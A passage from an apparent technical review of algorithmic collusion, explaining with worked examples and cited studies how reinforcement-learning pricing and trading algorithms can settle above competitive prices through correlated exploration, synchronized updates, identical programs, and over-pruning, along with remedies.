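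Prices can end above the competitive level when the sellers' price experiments are correlated. Suppose each of two sellers switches between a normal price and a higher test price. For either seller, r is the chance that the rival charges its test price when the seller does, minus the chance that the rival charges it when the seller does not. If these chances are 70% and 30%, r is 0.4, which gives a price of 1.74 in the market above. If both sellers always charge their test prices at the same times, r is 1 and the price reaches the monopoly level.

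Light and Wang suggest several ways such a link could arise without any agreement. Sellers may use the same repricing software, a platform may limit how often they can update their prices, or many of them may reset their prices at night. Any method that learns average demand from a seller's own prices has this problem, whether or not it fits a straight line, because it also picks up the effect of the rival price changes that usually accompany the seller's own.

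Two other papers, which Baek and colleagues summarize, also trace high prices to an additional link between sellers. In *Driven to Collusion*, Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) study sellers that keep changing their prices independently. These changes alone lead to the competitive price, but prices rise above it when sellers also imitate each other's prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) derive a condition under which sellers with the wrong demand model still converge to the competitive price. They find that prices can be higher when sellers' exploration is correlated or when their algorithms respond at different speeds.

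These results are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about experiments. In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers stop experimenting, so their independent variation stays fixed while their joint moves keep adding to the joint variation. In Light and Wang's model, every batch contains new independent variation, and each line is fitted to only one batch, so the sellers' joint moves between batches never enter the estimate.

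Wu and Zeevi prove that even sellers who fit their lines to their entire history, rather than discarding old data, reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting at a constant rate, but that the final price can depend on chance if their experiments fade. The outcome therefore depends on whether the data that sellers use keep gaining enough independent price variation to outweigh their joint moves.

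Sellers can also correct the bias by adding the missing prices to their models. Light and Wang prove that if every seller includes every rival's price, prices converge to the competitive level even when the experiments are correlated. The experiments can't be perfectly correlated, because no regression can separate the effects of two prices that always move together.

Adding only some of the missing rivals' prices to the demand model can make sellers charge too little. Suppose several small sellers observe one major seller but not each other, and their price experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the major seller's and 0.5 with one another's. If all the experiments are equally large, then once a small seller controls for the major seller's price, the r between that seller and another small seller is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = −0.39. A negative r makes buyers look more sensitive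 to price than they are. Light and Wang show that prices can then fall below the competitive level and return to it only when sellers also observe the remaining rivals.

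## Learners that experiment rarely or in step with each other

Prices that move together can mislead even sellers that never fit a demand curve. Suppose a learner keeps one value estimate for each price, and its rival has usually charged the same price as it did. Its estimates then compare the profit when both charge a high price with the profit when both charge a low one, but it needs to compare the profit from each of its own prices given what the rival is charging.

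### How the worse price comes to look better

Synchronicity is how often the other agent takes the same action as oneself in the same round. Douglas and colleagues measure it separately for each action. In the two-price game, let s(H) be the share of a seller's H rounds in which the rival also charged H, and s(L) the share of its L rounds in which the rival also charged L. The seller's average profits are then

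average for H = 0.7 × s(H)

average for L = 0.3 × s(L) + 1 × (1 − s(L)) = 1 − 0.7 × s(L)

H looks better when 0.7 × s(H) + 0.7 × s(L) is greater than 1. If both shares equal s, this happens when s is above about 0.71. At s = 0.8, H has averaged 0.56 and L 0.44, even though L earns 0.3 more than H whatever the rival does.

The price the sellers matched on also matters, because H can look better than L only after a seller has experienced some rounds in which both charged L. Suppose the sellers charged the same price in 10 of 12 rounds and each undercut the other once. If all 10 matches were at H, each seller charged L only once and earned 1 that round, so L looks better. If five matches were at H and five at L, H averaged 0.58 and L averaged 0.42, so H looks better.

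Douglas and colleagues prove that, in any prisoner's dilemma, L always looks better if the two sellers' choices are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But sellers that experiment independently can still make correlated choices, because their estimates depend on both sellers' past prices.

### Spontaneous coupling

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed how this correlation arises between Q-learners that have no memory and explore at a constant rate. They call it "spontaneous coupling". The table shows one cycle in the two-price game, with illustrative starting estimates. The sellers have a learning rate of 0.1 and give no weight to future rounds.

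| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards | B's estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | H | H | H 0.70, L 0.67 | H 0.70, L 0.64 |
| 1 | L (experiment) | H | H 0.70, L 0.703 | H 0.63, L 0.64 |
| 2 | L | L | H 0.70, L 0.663 | H 0.63, L 0.606 |
| 3 | H | H | H 0.70, L 0.663 | H 0.637, L 0.606 |

Both sellers begin at H. In round 1, seller A happens to try L and earns 1, which lifts its estimate for L just above its estimate for H. Seller B earns nothing at H that round and now rates L higher too. Both charge L in round 2 and earn only 0.3, so their estimates for L drop. Their estimates for H don't change because neither seller charged H. Seller A still values H at 0.70, based entirely on rounds in which seller B also charged H. H now looks better to both sellers, so both return to it in round 3.

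Because the sellers return to H together, H earns 0.7 again and seller A's outdated estimate is right again. Seller A would have had to try H alone in round 2 to discover that H earns nothing against L. With an exploration rate of 10%, a seller tries the price it rates lower in only 5% of rounds, so such a short phase of low prices usually ends before that happens.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated a game in which two learners each decide whether to put two dollars into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the learners split it equally. Whatever the other does, each earns more by keeping the money. When the learners explored 10% of the time, they settled on keeping it only if g was low. At higher values of g, they cycled irregularly and contributed much of the time.

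To explain the cycles, the researchers approximate the learners by a continuous-time system in which updates are very small and very frequent. If both learners start with the same estimates, a cooperative state exists only when the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

The two-price game is this game with g = 1.4, in different units, so its limit is about 0.35. At g = 1.8 the limit is 0.67. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set the exploration rate at 0.1 or lower. Even below the limit, sellers with unfavourable starting estimates settle at L. But Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that two-price sellers that do become coupled prefer H about 95% of the time at an exploration rate of 0.1.

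Real learners update in discrete, random steps, so coupling may be harder to reach than the formula suggests. Conjeaud (2026) simulated the same game in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* and detected no coupling when g was below 1.4. As g approached 2, coupling appeared for up to 80% of the combinations of exploration rates. The two-price game is therefore a borderline case, and coupling is a greater risk where the gain from undercutting is small compared with the gain from joint high prices.

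### Learning about every price at the same speed

Low exploration causes trouble because a seller then learns about its two prices at very different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza define an action's relative learning rate as

learning rate for that action / sum of the learning rates for all actions

With 10% exploration, a seller that prefers H updates its estimate for H in 95% of rounds and its estimate for L in 5%. These rates swap when the seller prefers L. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in every prisoner's dilemma, two identical learners that start from the same estimates can sustain a cooperative state for some range of unequal rates.

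If the rates are equal, the learner ends up preferring its dominant action. The proof holds for any number of opponents, whatever learning rules they use. One way to equalize the rates is to update every estimate in every round, using what each action would have earned against the rivals' actual choices. In the two-price game, L always earns 0.3 more than H against the same rival price, so each update moves the gap between the two estimates towards 0.3. From the starting estimates in the table, seller A would prefer L for good after one round and seller B after two.

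In most markets, sellers can choose among many prices, and none is dominant. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in such markets, learners with equal rates and a little exploration settle only on actions that survive the repeated elimination of dominated ones. Nisan and Zerah showed that in the standard two-seller market, only prices close to the competitive one survive this elimination.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared learners that update one price with learners that update many. Two sellers offered the same product at a unit cost of 2 and could choose among 100 prices up to 10. The cheaper seller sold one unit, or each sold half a unit if their prices were equal. The competitive outcomes on this grid were 2.03 and 2.13, and the monopoly price was 10.

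The sellers had no memory, ignored the future and always charged the price with the highest estimate. They started with random estimates between 10 and 20, more than any price could earn. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

| Estimates that the sellers update | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price they charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Also any price whose estimate conflicts with downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
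| Every price, using exact profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The median price of 8.34 corresponds to a collusion index of 0.79, calculated from prices with the higher competitive outcome as the baseline. The sellers in the first row stopped changing their prices when they happened to charge the same price and it earned at least as much as they estimated any other price would. In one run, they matched prices 22 times before settling at 8.89.

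The sellers in the second row needed very little extra information. Suppose one charges 6 and sells half a unit. At a price of 8 it would have sold no more than half a unit, so it could have earned at most 3. If its estimate for 8 is 12, it moves that estimate towards 3, without seeing the rival's price or knowing the demand curve. Because the market and the sellers' aims were the same in all three versions, the comparison is strong evidence that the high prices in the first row came from not learning about untried prices.

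Platforms could supply such information too. Banchio and Skrzypacz, whose work Conjeaud summarizes, found that Q-learners stopped colluding in first-price auctions when they could see the previous highest bid and use it to work out what a different bid would have earned.

The remedy is less effective for learners that remember past prices and value future profit. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that such sellers could still price above the competitive level when they updated their estimates for every price, though their prices were significantly lower than those of sellers that updated the estimate for only one.

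### Whether random experiments are enough

Experimentation can in principle replace information about untried prices, but a seller may need a great deal of it. In their 2023 paper, Asker and colleagues let sellers without memory experiment at random for twice as long as the original learners had taken to settle. The sellers then stopped experimenting and continued until their prices settled. The random experimentation lowered prices only a little, and much less than knowing that demand slopes downward did.

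Calvano and colleagues, in contrast, found that random exploration brought prices down almost to cost. The two results may differ because the sellers explored for different lengths of time. A seller that explores only briefly gets few useful observations of each price when it has 100 prices to test and its rival is also changing its price.

Abada and Lambin (2023), whose Q-learners reached high prices in a simulated electricity market, also attribute such "seemingly collusive outcomes" mainly to a lack of exploration, according to Conjeaud and colleagues. In later work with Tchakarov, Abada and Lambin found that more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding.

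### Changing prices at different times

In the cycle above, the sellers could return to H together because both chose a new price in every round. Conjeaud and colleagues instead had two Q-learners without memory change their prices at random times, in the standard two-seller market with 20 possible prices. Whenever one changed its price, the other changed its own at the same moment with probability q, so they always moved together at q = 1 and moved independently at q = 0.

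The researchers ran each combination of q and exploration rate 100 times and measured collusion with an index based on profit. At each exploration rate, the index was higher when the sellers changed their prices together more often. There was hardly any collusion when q was low, and the outcome at q = 0 was comparable to competition.

The index rose again at very high exploration rates because sellers that pick prices at random often pick high ones. Their profits can then exceed the competitive level even though they have not learned to coordinate.

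A second experiment showed how coordination breaks down. The researchers gave the sellers two prices and a 20% exploration rate, and had them change prices together for 100,000 updates. The sellers went through the usual cycles. The researchers then had each seller change its price at independent times. When one seller returned to H, its rival was still charging L, so the first seller earned little and soon went back to L. In the run they present, the value estimates kept falling until both sellers charged L most of the time.

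How much this reduces the risk depends on the market. Bidders in a repeated auction have to act at the same time, while shops change prices when stock runs low or demand picks up, which can happen to one seller and not the other. The shared software and platform limits that Light and Wang describe could still make sellers change prices at the same time. The reduction in risk also depends on what sellers can see. In the same study, learners that could see the rival's current price kept profits high even when they changed prices independently.

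"Asynchronous" has two meanings in this research. Asker and colleagues use it for a learner that updates only the action it took, which raises prices. Conjeaud and colleagues use it for sellers that change prices at different times, which lowers prices.

### Two copies of the same program

Some learners match each other's prices because they follow the same rule and see the same results. A common example is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which explores without random draws except to break ties. In round t, it gives every price an index

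index = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / number of times charged)

and charges the price with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried. A price that the seller has never charged has an infinite index, so the seller tries each price once before it repeats any. In a stable market, a monopolist using this rule would eventually find its best price.

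The next table follows two such sellers in the two-price game. They start with different prices, which looks like a bad start for coordination.

| Round | A charges | B charges | Average for H afterwards | Average for L afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | L | A: 0, B: none | A: none, B: 1 |
| 2 | L | H | 0 for both | 1 for both |
| 3 | L | L | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | L | L | 0 | 0.53 |
| 5 | H | H | 0.35 | 0.53 |
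| 6 | H | H | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 7 | L | L | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | H | H | 0.53 | 0.48 |

After two rounds, each seller has earned nothing at H and 1 at L, so L looks much better. But their records are now identical, so the rule gives them the same price in every later round. Neither seller undercuts the other again, so L never again earns 1, and its average falls towards 0.3. In round 5, the bonus for H is large enough that both sellers try it again, and each earns 0.7. By round 8, H has the higher average.

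Hansen, Misra and Pai prove that this happens in any such game with two prices and no random variation in demand. From the third round on, the sellers always charge the same price as each other, and the share of rounds in which they charge L shrinks to zero.

Douglas and colleagues' proof for identical learners covers any deterministic learning rule that tries each action at least once and uses only average profits and how often the learner took each action. For the upper-confidence-bound rule, the proof also allows random tie-breaking in the first rounds if the exploration bonus is large enough.

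### Why the kind of exploration matters

Douglas and colleagues found that learners whose exploration fades out sometimes settle on H. Identical learners without randomness always do, and constant explorers never do.

Suppose two sellers explore at a constant rate of 10% and average all their past profits. While both prefer H, the average profit from H approaches 0.665 and the average from L approaches 0.965, so L eventually overtakes H. While both prefer L, the averages approach 0.035 for H and 0.335 for L, so L stays ahead.

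Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose learners also explored at a constant rate. First, Douglas and colleagues count sellers as colluding only if, after some point, both prefer H in every round. Coupled sellers keep falling back to L, so they would not qualify even if they charged H 95% of the time. Second, Banchio and Mantegazza's learners always give the newest profit a fixed weight, so their estimates keep swinging, whereas Douglas and colleagues' learners average over all past rounds, so their estimates move less and less.

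Continual exploration can also fail if both sellers follow the same timetable. Douglas and colleagues give an example in which each seller charges H with probability 99% in even rounds and 51% in odd rounds. The sellers randomize independently, but they still tend to charge H in the same rounds. For some payoffs, this makes H look better.

When the sellers stop exploring, the result depends on what they happened to see. Suppose both choose prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the price with the higher average payoff. After one round, the probability that both commit to H is 25%, the chance that both tried it. This probability falls exponentially as they explore for longer. In the two-price game, it is about 1% after 50 rounds, according to the researchers' approximation.

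A gradual decline in exploration can have the opposite effect. At first both sellers choose almost at random, so L looks better and both move to it. Its average then falls towards 0.3. The average for H barely changes, because the sellers now rarely try it. Most of their experience with H comes from the early rounds. If exploration faded slowly, the rival was also charging H in only about a quarter of those experiments, so the average for H is about 0.7 / 4 = 0.175.

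In the two-price game, 0.175 is less than 0.3, so the sellers usually stay at L. If joint low prices paid 0.1 instead, H would look better. Both sellers would return to H when they had nearly stopped exploring, so an early price war would lead to permanent high prices. In Douglas and colleagues' simulations of 10,000 rounds, sellers mostly ended at H when the payoff from joint low prices was less than about a quarter of the payoff from joint high prices. Making exploration fade more slowly, which increases total exploration, did not remove this outcome. It mainly sharpened the boundary between the two outcomes.

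### Noise in demand

Two copies of a program keep identical records only if they earn identical profits. Random variation in demand makes their profits, and therefore their records, differ. Hansen, Misra and Pai tested how much variation this takes. Their two sellers used a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule with 91 possible prices. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. Each simulation lasted two million rounds, and the largest possible profit ranged from one-tenth to ten times the size of the random variation.

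When the noise was large, the sellers ended at the competitive price. When it was small, their prices were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price and closely correlated with each other. A single owner of both products found the monopoly price at every noise level. Large noise therefore stopped two separate sellers from experimenting in step, but didn't prevent the rule from learning a good price.

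Two further comparisons support this explanation. At every noise level, sellers that explored at random in 1% of rounds reached competitive prices, and the market reached the monopoly price when one seller copied the other's price.

Hansen, Misra and Pai also looked for this pattern on Amazon, using prices that other researchers had collected for 830 products in 2014 and 2015. They compared the two most prominent sellers of each product and used variation in the number of new reviews as a rough measure of how noisy demand was. Where demand was steadiest, the two sellers charged more relative to everyone else. The two sellers' prices also tended to be more correlated, although this was not statistically significant. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence because the data did not include costs, demand or the sellers' algorithms. Prominent sellers might charge more for products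 with steady demand for other reasons.

Noise had a similar effect when Douglas and colleagues simulated a market with 100 possible prices and a competitive price of 3. Two upper-confidence-bound learners charged the maximum price of 10 without noise, but with noise they generally charged less than sellers that explored for a fixed period and then committed to a price.

### Sellers that differ

Competing firms are unlikely to run the same program from the same moment. Douglas and colleagues therefore simulated upper-confidence-bound learners with different exploration bonuses, drawing the payoffs at random. Both learners ended up preferring H in 41.3% of 73,000 games. When the programs were identical but one started up to 99 rounds before the other, both ended up preferring H in 37.7% of 71,000 games. The length of the head start made little difference, with rates of 38.6% for delays of less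 than 20 rounds and 36.0% for delays of 80 or more.

Exact symmetry guarantees high prices in this setting, but they remain common without it. Without symmetry, prices are also hard to predict, because a slight change in the payoffs or in one learner's bonus could switch the outcome. Even a regulator who inspected both programs might be unable to tell where prices would end up.

Differences between learners matter more for coupled Q-learners. Conjeaud found that coupling was typically less likely when one seller explored much more than the other. The seller that explores more discovers the advantage of L sooner and undercuts its rival for a while. The rival then earns so little at H that its estimate of H falls and it moves to L too. Conjeaud also proved that if one learner never explores and the other does, both end up preferring the competitive action.

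### More than two sellers

Coordination should be less likely with more sellers, because each has to match several others by chance, and the simulations are consistent with this. Asker and colleagues found that five sellers without memory showed little tendency to settle above the competitive price, even when they learned only from the price they had charged. When Conjeaud extended the shared-pool game to more players, with g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of about 8%, the average payoff fell as the number of players grew.

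For upper-confidence-bound learners and similar rules, Douglas and colleagues only conjecture that larger and more varied groups would coordinate less. Variety may matter more than group size. However many sellers there are, if they all run the same program without randomness, start together and earn the same profit as each other whenever they charge the same price, they will have identical records and charge the same price in every round.

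## Learners that abandon good actions after bad early results

Random variation in demand can lower prices by stopping two copies of a program from moving in step, but it can raise prices when other kinds of learners compete. A learner that has bad luck with an action may give it up, even if the action is better on average. If that action is the competitive one, the learner's rivals benefit, and the learner may too.

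### Why bad luck does more lasting damage than good luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a volatile action pays 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. A learner tries each action once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far, staying with the volatile action if they tie. If the first volatile result is 0, the learner never tries that action again, so its estimate stays at 0. If the first result is 3, the estimate is also wrong, but the learner keeps choosing the action, so further results can correct it.

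This learner drops the volatile action after the first try in 50% of cases and after a later run of bad luck in another 12%. It therefore has a 62% chance of ending up with the safe action, although the volatile one's average reward is 50% higher. The opposite mistake, overrating a bad action, is temporary. If the volatile action yielded 3 only one time in six, the learner might overrate it at first but would eventually drop it.

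Exploration reduces this asymmetry but does not remove it. At 10% exploration, the learner still takes its preferred action 19 times as often as the other, so it has far more chances to correct an overestimate than an underestimate.

A faster learning rate also makes the safe action look better far more often. At a fixed rate of 0.1, the learner's estimate for the volatile action typically differs from the true average of 1.5 by about 0.34, compared with 0.11 at a rate of 0.01. The safe action looks better once that estimate falls 0.5 below the true average.

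Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in people and organizations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. In their models, learners who repeated what had worked came to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they did not dislike risk. Slower learning and less precise choices reduced the bias, but also made learners stay longer with options that really were poor.

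### Speculators who gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, argue that the same asymmetry can make trading programs coordinate. In their simulated market, a new asset appears in every period. Its value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and two speculators know the value before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset and sells 500 units for every unit by which the price exceeds 1, or buys as much when the price is below 1. A market maker sets the price, mainly to avoid building up a large position of its own. The price is then very nearly

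price = 1 + (both speculators' orders + noise traders' orders) / 500

A speculator's profit is its order multiplied by the gap between the asset's value and its price. Suppose the asset is worth 2 and the noise orders happen to be zero. Two speculators acting as a cartel would each buy 125 units, while in the single-period Nash equilibrium each would buy 167. The table shows what one speculator earns.

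| One speculator's order | Rival buys 125 | Rival buys 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

With only these two orders, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the small order is the cooperative action. If both speculators place the small order, the price rises only to 1.50, so they pay less than the competitive price of 1.67. The price is also further from the asset's true value of 2, so everyone else learns less from it about what the asset is worth.

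Dou and colleagues used Q-learners as the speculators. Each chose among 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. Its state consisted of the last period's price and value and the current value, so its table had 46,500 entries. The learning rate was fixed at 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.95. Exploration faded so slowly that random choices alone tested each order size more than 1.3 million times. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped each one when neither speculator had changed its strategy for a million periods. They measured coordination with the profit version of the collusion index.

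### Retaliation in quiet markets

The average index was well above 0 at every noise level, but it was highest when noise was low or high. When the noise orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, the index averaged about 0.75, which meant profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

At this noise level, the speculators used a price-trigger strategy, in which they held back until the price moved further than the asset's value justified, then traded aggressively for a while. To test this, the researchers added an unexpected noise order after the speculators had finished learning. An order of 0.25% of a speculator's usual size had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading in the next period and weaker bursts in the period after. When the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order, both traded aggressively in the next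 period and lost money.

The speculators could learn this without reasoning about retaliation. While both explored at random, large orders looked best, so both began by trading aggressively. Their estimates for large orders then fell. In periods that followed a moderate price move, those estimates eventually dropped below the ones for small orders, and both speculators began to hold back. This kept the next price moderate too, so they continued to hold back. After sharp price moves, large orders still looked best, so both traded aggressively, which acted as the punishment.

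The coordination depended on memory. When Dou and colleagues trained speculators that could not see the last price, the index fell to zero. In numerical tests, they also found that no small change of strategy would have increased profits, although the strategies did not meet every condition of the theoretical equilibrium. The behavior is therefore close to strategic coordination, even though the programs reached it by trial and error.

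### Over-pruning in noisy markets

One speculator can punish the other only if the price reveals what the other did. Noise hides this information. As the standard deviation of the noise orders rose from about 3 to about 20, the share of simulations with price-trigger strategies fell from nearly all to almost none. Yet the index rose again at higher noise levels.

Dou and colleagues attribute the recovery to "over-pruning", in which learners discard aggressive orders too early. Suppose noise trading has a standard deviation of 100 and the asset is worth 2. If noise traders buy 100 units, the price rises by 0.2, which costs a speculator 33 if it ordered 167 units and 25 if it ordered 125. In the table, the larger order earns only 3.5 to 6.9 more. Luck therefore easily outweighs this advantage, and bad luck hurts the larger order more. After heavy losses, the speculator avoids the larger order,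 so its low estimate of that order's value lasts, whereas after lucky gains it repeats the order and the high estimate comes down.

The outcome resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, because the speculators are wrong only about orders they have stopped placing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategies "artificial intelligence". When the researchers forced one speculator in the noisy market to place a larger order, it earned more in that period, at the other's expense. It then went back to its smaller order, and the other never reacted.

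Four comparisons help to separate the two mechanisms.

| Change | Effect on the index in quiet markets | Effect in noisy markets |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| More weight on future profits | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Higher learning rate | No consistent direction | Rises |
| More speculators | Falls from four speculators upwards | Falls |

The second row is the most informative, because a threat of future losses works only on an agent that cares about the future. The third row comes from the March 2025 version of the paper, in which Dou and colleagues found that the index in the noisy market was about 0.2 when both speculators had a learning rate of 0.001, 0.7 at 0.01 and 0.8 at 0.1. How quickly exploration faded made little difference, probably because the latest 100 updates carry 63% of the weight in an estimate at a fixed rate of 0.01, so the speculators had forgotten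 most of their early experiments.

These figures are good evidence that a limit on learning causes most of the coordination in noisy markets, but weaker evidence that the limit is over-pruning. The speculators could choose only from a narrow range of orders. Two speculators that picked from this range at random would score about 0.68 by the formulas above, almost the same as the speculators with a learning rate of 0.01. Those speculators' estimates may have been too noisy to rank the orders. Noise is a harder explanation to accept for an index of 0.8, which requires speculators to choose smaller orders more often, as expected from over-pruning.

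Dou and colleagues also found over-pruning, at both low and high noise, in a market where the investors who ignore news traded only 5 units, instead of 500, for each unit of price. They argue that the market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators must trade cautiously to hide what they know, and prices become too noisy to reveal a deviation. They prove that price-trigger strategies cannot work if the group of investors who ignore news is small enough. In the simulated case, however, their pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of the value a weight of only 0.4%. The main difference is that the market is a hundredth of the size, so a noise standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect as 10 in the larger market. These runs therefore mostly confirm the effect of noise.

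### Whether better learning removes it

The two mechanisms need opposite remedies. Removing the speculators' memory of prices ended coordination in the quiet market. In the noisy market, they already made little use of that memory, and slower, more accurate learning lowered the index. Dou and colleagues warn that a rule limiting the memory or complexity of trading programs could prevent price-trigger strategies but make over-pruning worse.

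They also describe over-pruning as a generic feature of reinforcement learning that persists in sophisticated settings. Later theoretical work suggests that over-pruning depends on how the learner updates and explores. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) prove that Q-learning traders can converge to the best strategy for an investor with the same information. The traders' learning rate fades over time, so luck averages out, and they never entirely stop trying any strategy. This result isn't a direct test of over-pruning, because each trader is too small to affect the price, so it gains nothing by holding back.

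Having many traders may not help if they all make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but that programs trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share errors. Over-pruning could cause a shared error even among programs with separate data, because it pushes each of them towards caution.

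### Who loses

In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Noise traders roughly broke even. When the standard deviation of the noise orders was 100, the speculators earned about the same, but noise traders lost 20 and the other investors lost 88. At a standard deviation of 250, noise traders lost about 125, while the investors who ignored news gained about 16. The market maker broke even throughout.

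Coordination caused only a small part of these losses. The speculators knew the asset's value in advance and would have earned about 49 each by competing, and holding back brought each of them about 5 more. Under the pricing formula, the noise traders' average loss depends only on their own orders, so the extra profit came from the investors who ignored news. These could include small investors who trade on price patterns and pension funds that buy the asset as a hedge. Holding back also made prices less informative and left them further from the asset's true value.

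Some critics object to calling any of this "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, while the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition.

### Why traders might stay with basic programs

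In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that speculators may settle on similarly basic programs, even if faster forgetting makes those programs learn badly. If one speculator upgraded, the others would lose money and have to upgrade too, until none of them earned much above the competitive profit.

They tested part of this argument by varying the two speculators' learning rates in the noisy market. When both used a rate of 0.1, each had an index of about 0.8. When one switched to 0.001, its index rose to 1.2 and the other's fell to 0.1. An index can exceed 1 because a speculator can take more than half of the cartel's profit. When both used 0.001, each had an index of 0.2.

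The choice of learning rate is therefore another prisoner's dilemma. Each speculator does better with the slower rate whichever of the two rates the other uses, but both do better if both keep the faster one. Dou and colleagues added a second layer of Q-learning that let each speculator choose its learning rate, and found that the speculators could coordinate on fast rates. Programs can therefore learn to keep a less sophisticated way of learning when the choice is part of their training. A firm might choose differently because it could gain a lot by switching to a slower rate first, although a slower rate also makes training longer and more expensive.

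### The climbing game: when the learners harm themselves

Dropping an action after bad results does not always help the group. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) with a game in which two agents each pick A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
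|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents do best when both pick A, which earns them 11. But while agent 2 is still experimenting at random, A earns agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3. B averages −5.7 and C averages 1.7. Agent 2 similarly averages −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Both agents therefore move to C and earn 5.

From there, they can improve one step at a time, which gives the "climbing game" its name. Agent 1 discovers that B earns 6 against C. Once agent 1 plays B, agent 2 can raise the payoff to 7 by also switching to B. They stop there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. If an agent's partner only ever picked A or B, the partner would have to pick A in more than 47% of rounds for A to have a higher average payoff than B.

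Both picking B is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent is wrong about what A would earn at that point. Their mistake was to judge A by its average result against a partner that was still experimenting. Outside noise caused the speculators' losses but not these bad results. The effect is still similar, because each agent drops A and then rarely sees how well it would do with a partner that had also learned to pick it. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), Paul Wiegand named this problem "relative overgeneralization", in which the learner prefers an action that does tolerably well with many partners to one that does best with the right partner.

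### Learning to overlook bad results

One remedy is for each agent to remember only the best payoff it has received from an action. In the climbing game, agent 1 would remember 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and agent 2 would also rate A highest. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed such an optimistic rule in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2000). They proved that it finds the best joint behaviour when payoffs and events are not random, provided that the agents keep exploring and have a way to settle on the same solution if several are equally good.

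Random payoffs can mislead an optimistic learner. Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko (2002) used a version of the climbing game in which two agents that both pick B receive 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only each action's best result rates B at 14 and A at 11. Their method, which also counts how often an action's best payoff occurs, worked on this version but not on one in which every payoff was random.

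As a compromise, lenient learners overlook low payoffs at first, when the partner is probably still experimenting, and take them more seriously as they gain experience. Liviu Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke analysed a simple version in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (2008), in which the learner collects several payoffs for an action and learns only from the highest. If each agent learns from the best of three payoffs against a random partner, A averages 6.6 for either agent, while the next-best action averages 5.4 for agent 1 and 5.5 for agent 2, so both would now prefer A. Panait and colleagues showed that more leniency lets learners reach the best outcome from a wider range of starting points. A related method, hysteretic Q-learning, learns from every result but uses a lower learning rate for bad ones.

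The problem also affects teams of neural networks. One common approach trains the agents together and combines their separate value estimates into an estimate for the team. Tabish Rashid and colleagues showed in *Weighted QMIX* (2020) that QMIX, a popular method of this kind, can miss the best joint action, and they reduced the problem by giving good joint actions more weight during training. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2024), Wenshuai Zhao and colleagues applied optimism to policy gradient methods by making agents ignore results that were worse than expected. Their method beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. These methods make the failure less common, but an agent that overlooks its partner's mistakes may also overlook real risks.

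Optimism, which leads teammates to their best joint outcome, would lead rival sellers to the competitive price. In the two-price game, a seller that remembered only the best result from each price would rate L at 1 and H at 0.7 once it had undercut its rival, and would charge L from then on.

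## Simple rules and small memories that sustain cooperation

A seller that remembers only its best results still compares its prices with one another. A simpler seller checks only whether its latest profit was good enough, keeping its price if it was and changing it if it wasn't. Two such sellers can stay at H indefinitely because neither looks for a better price.

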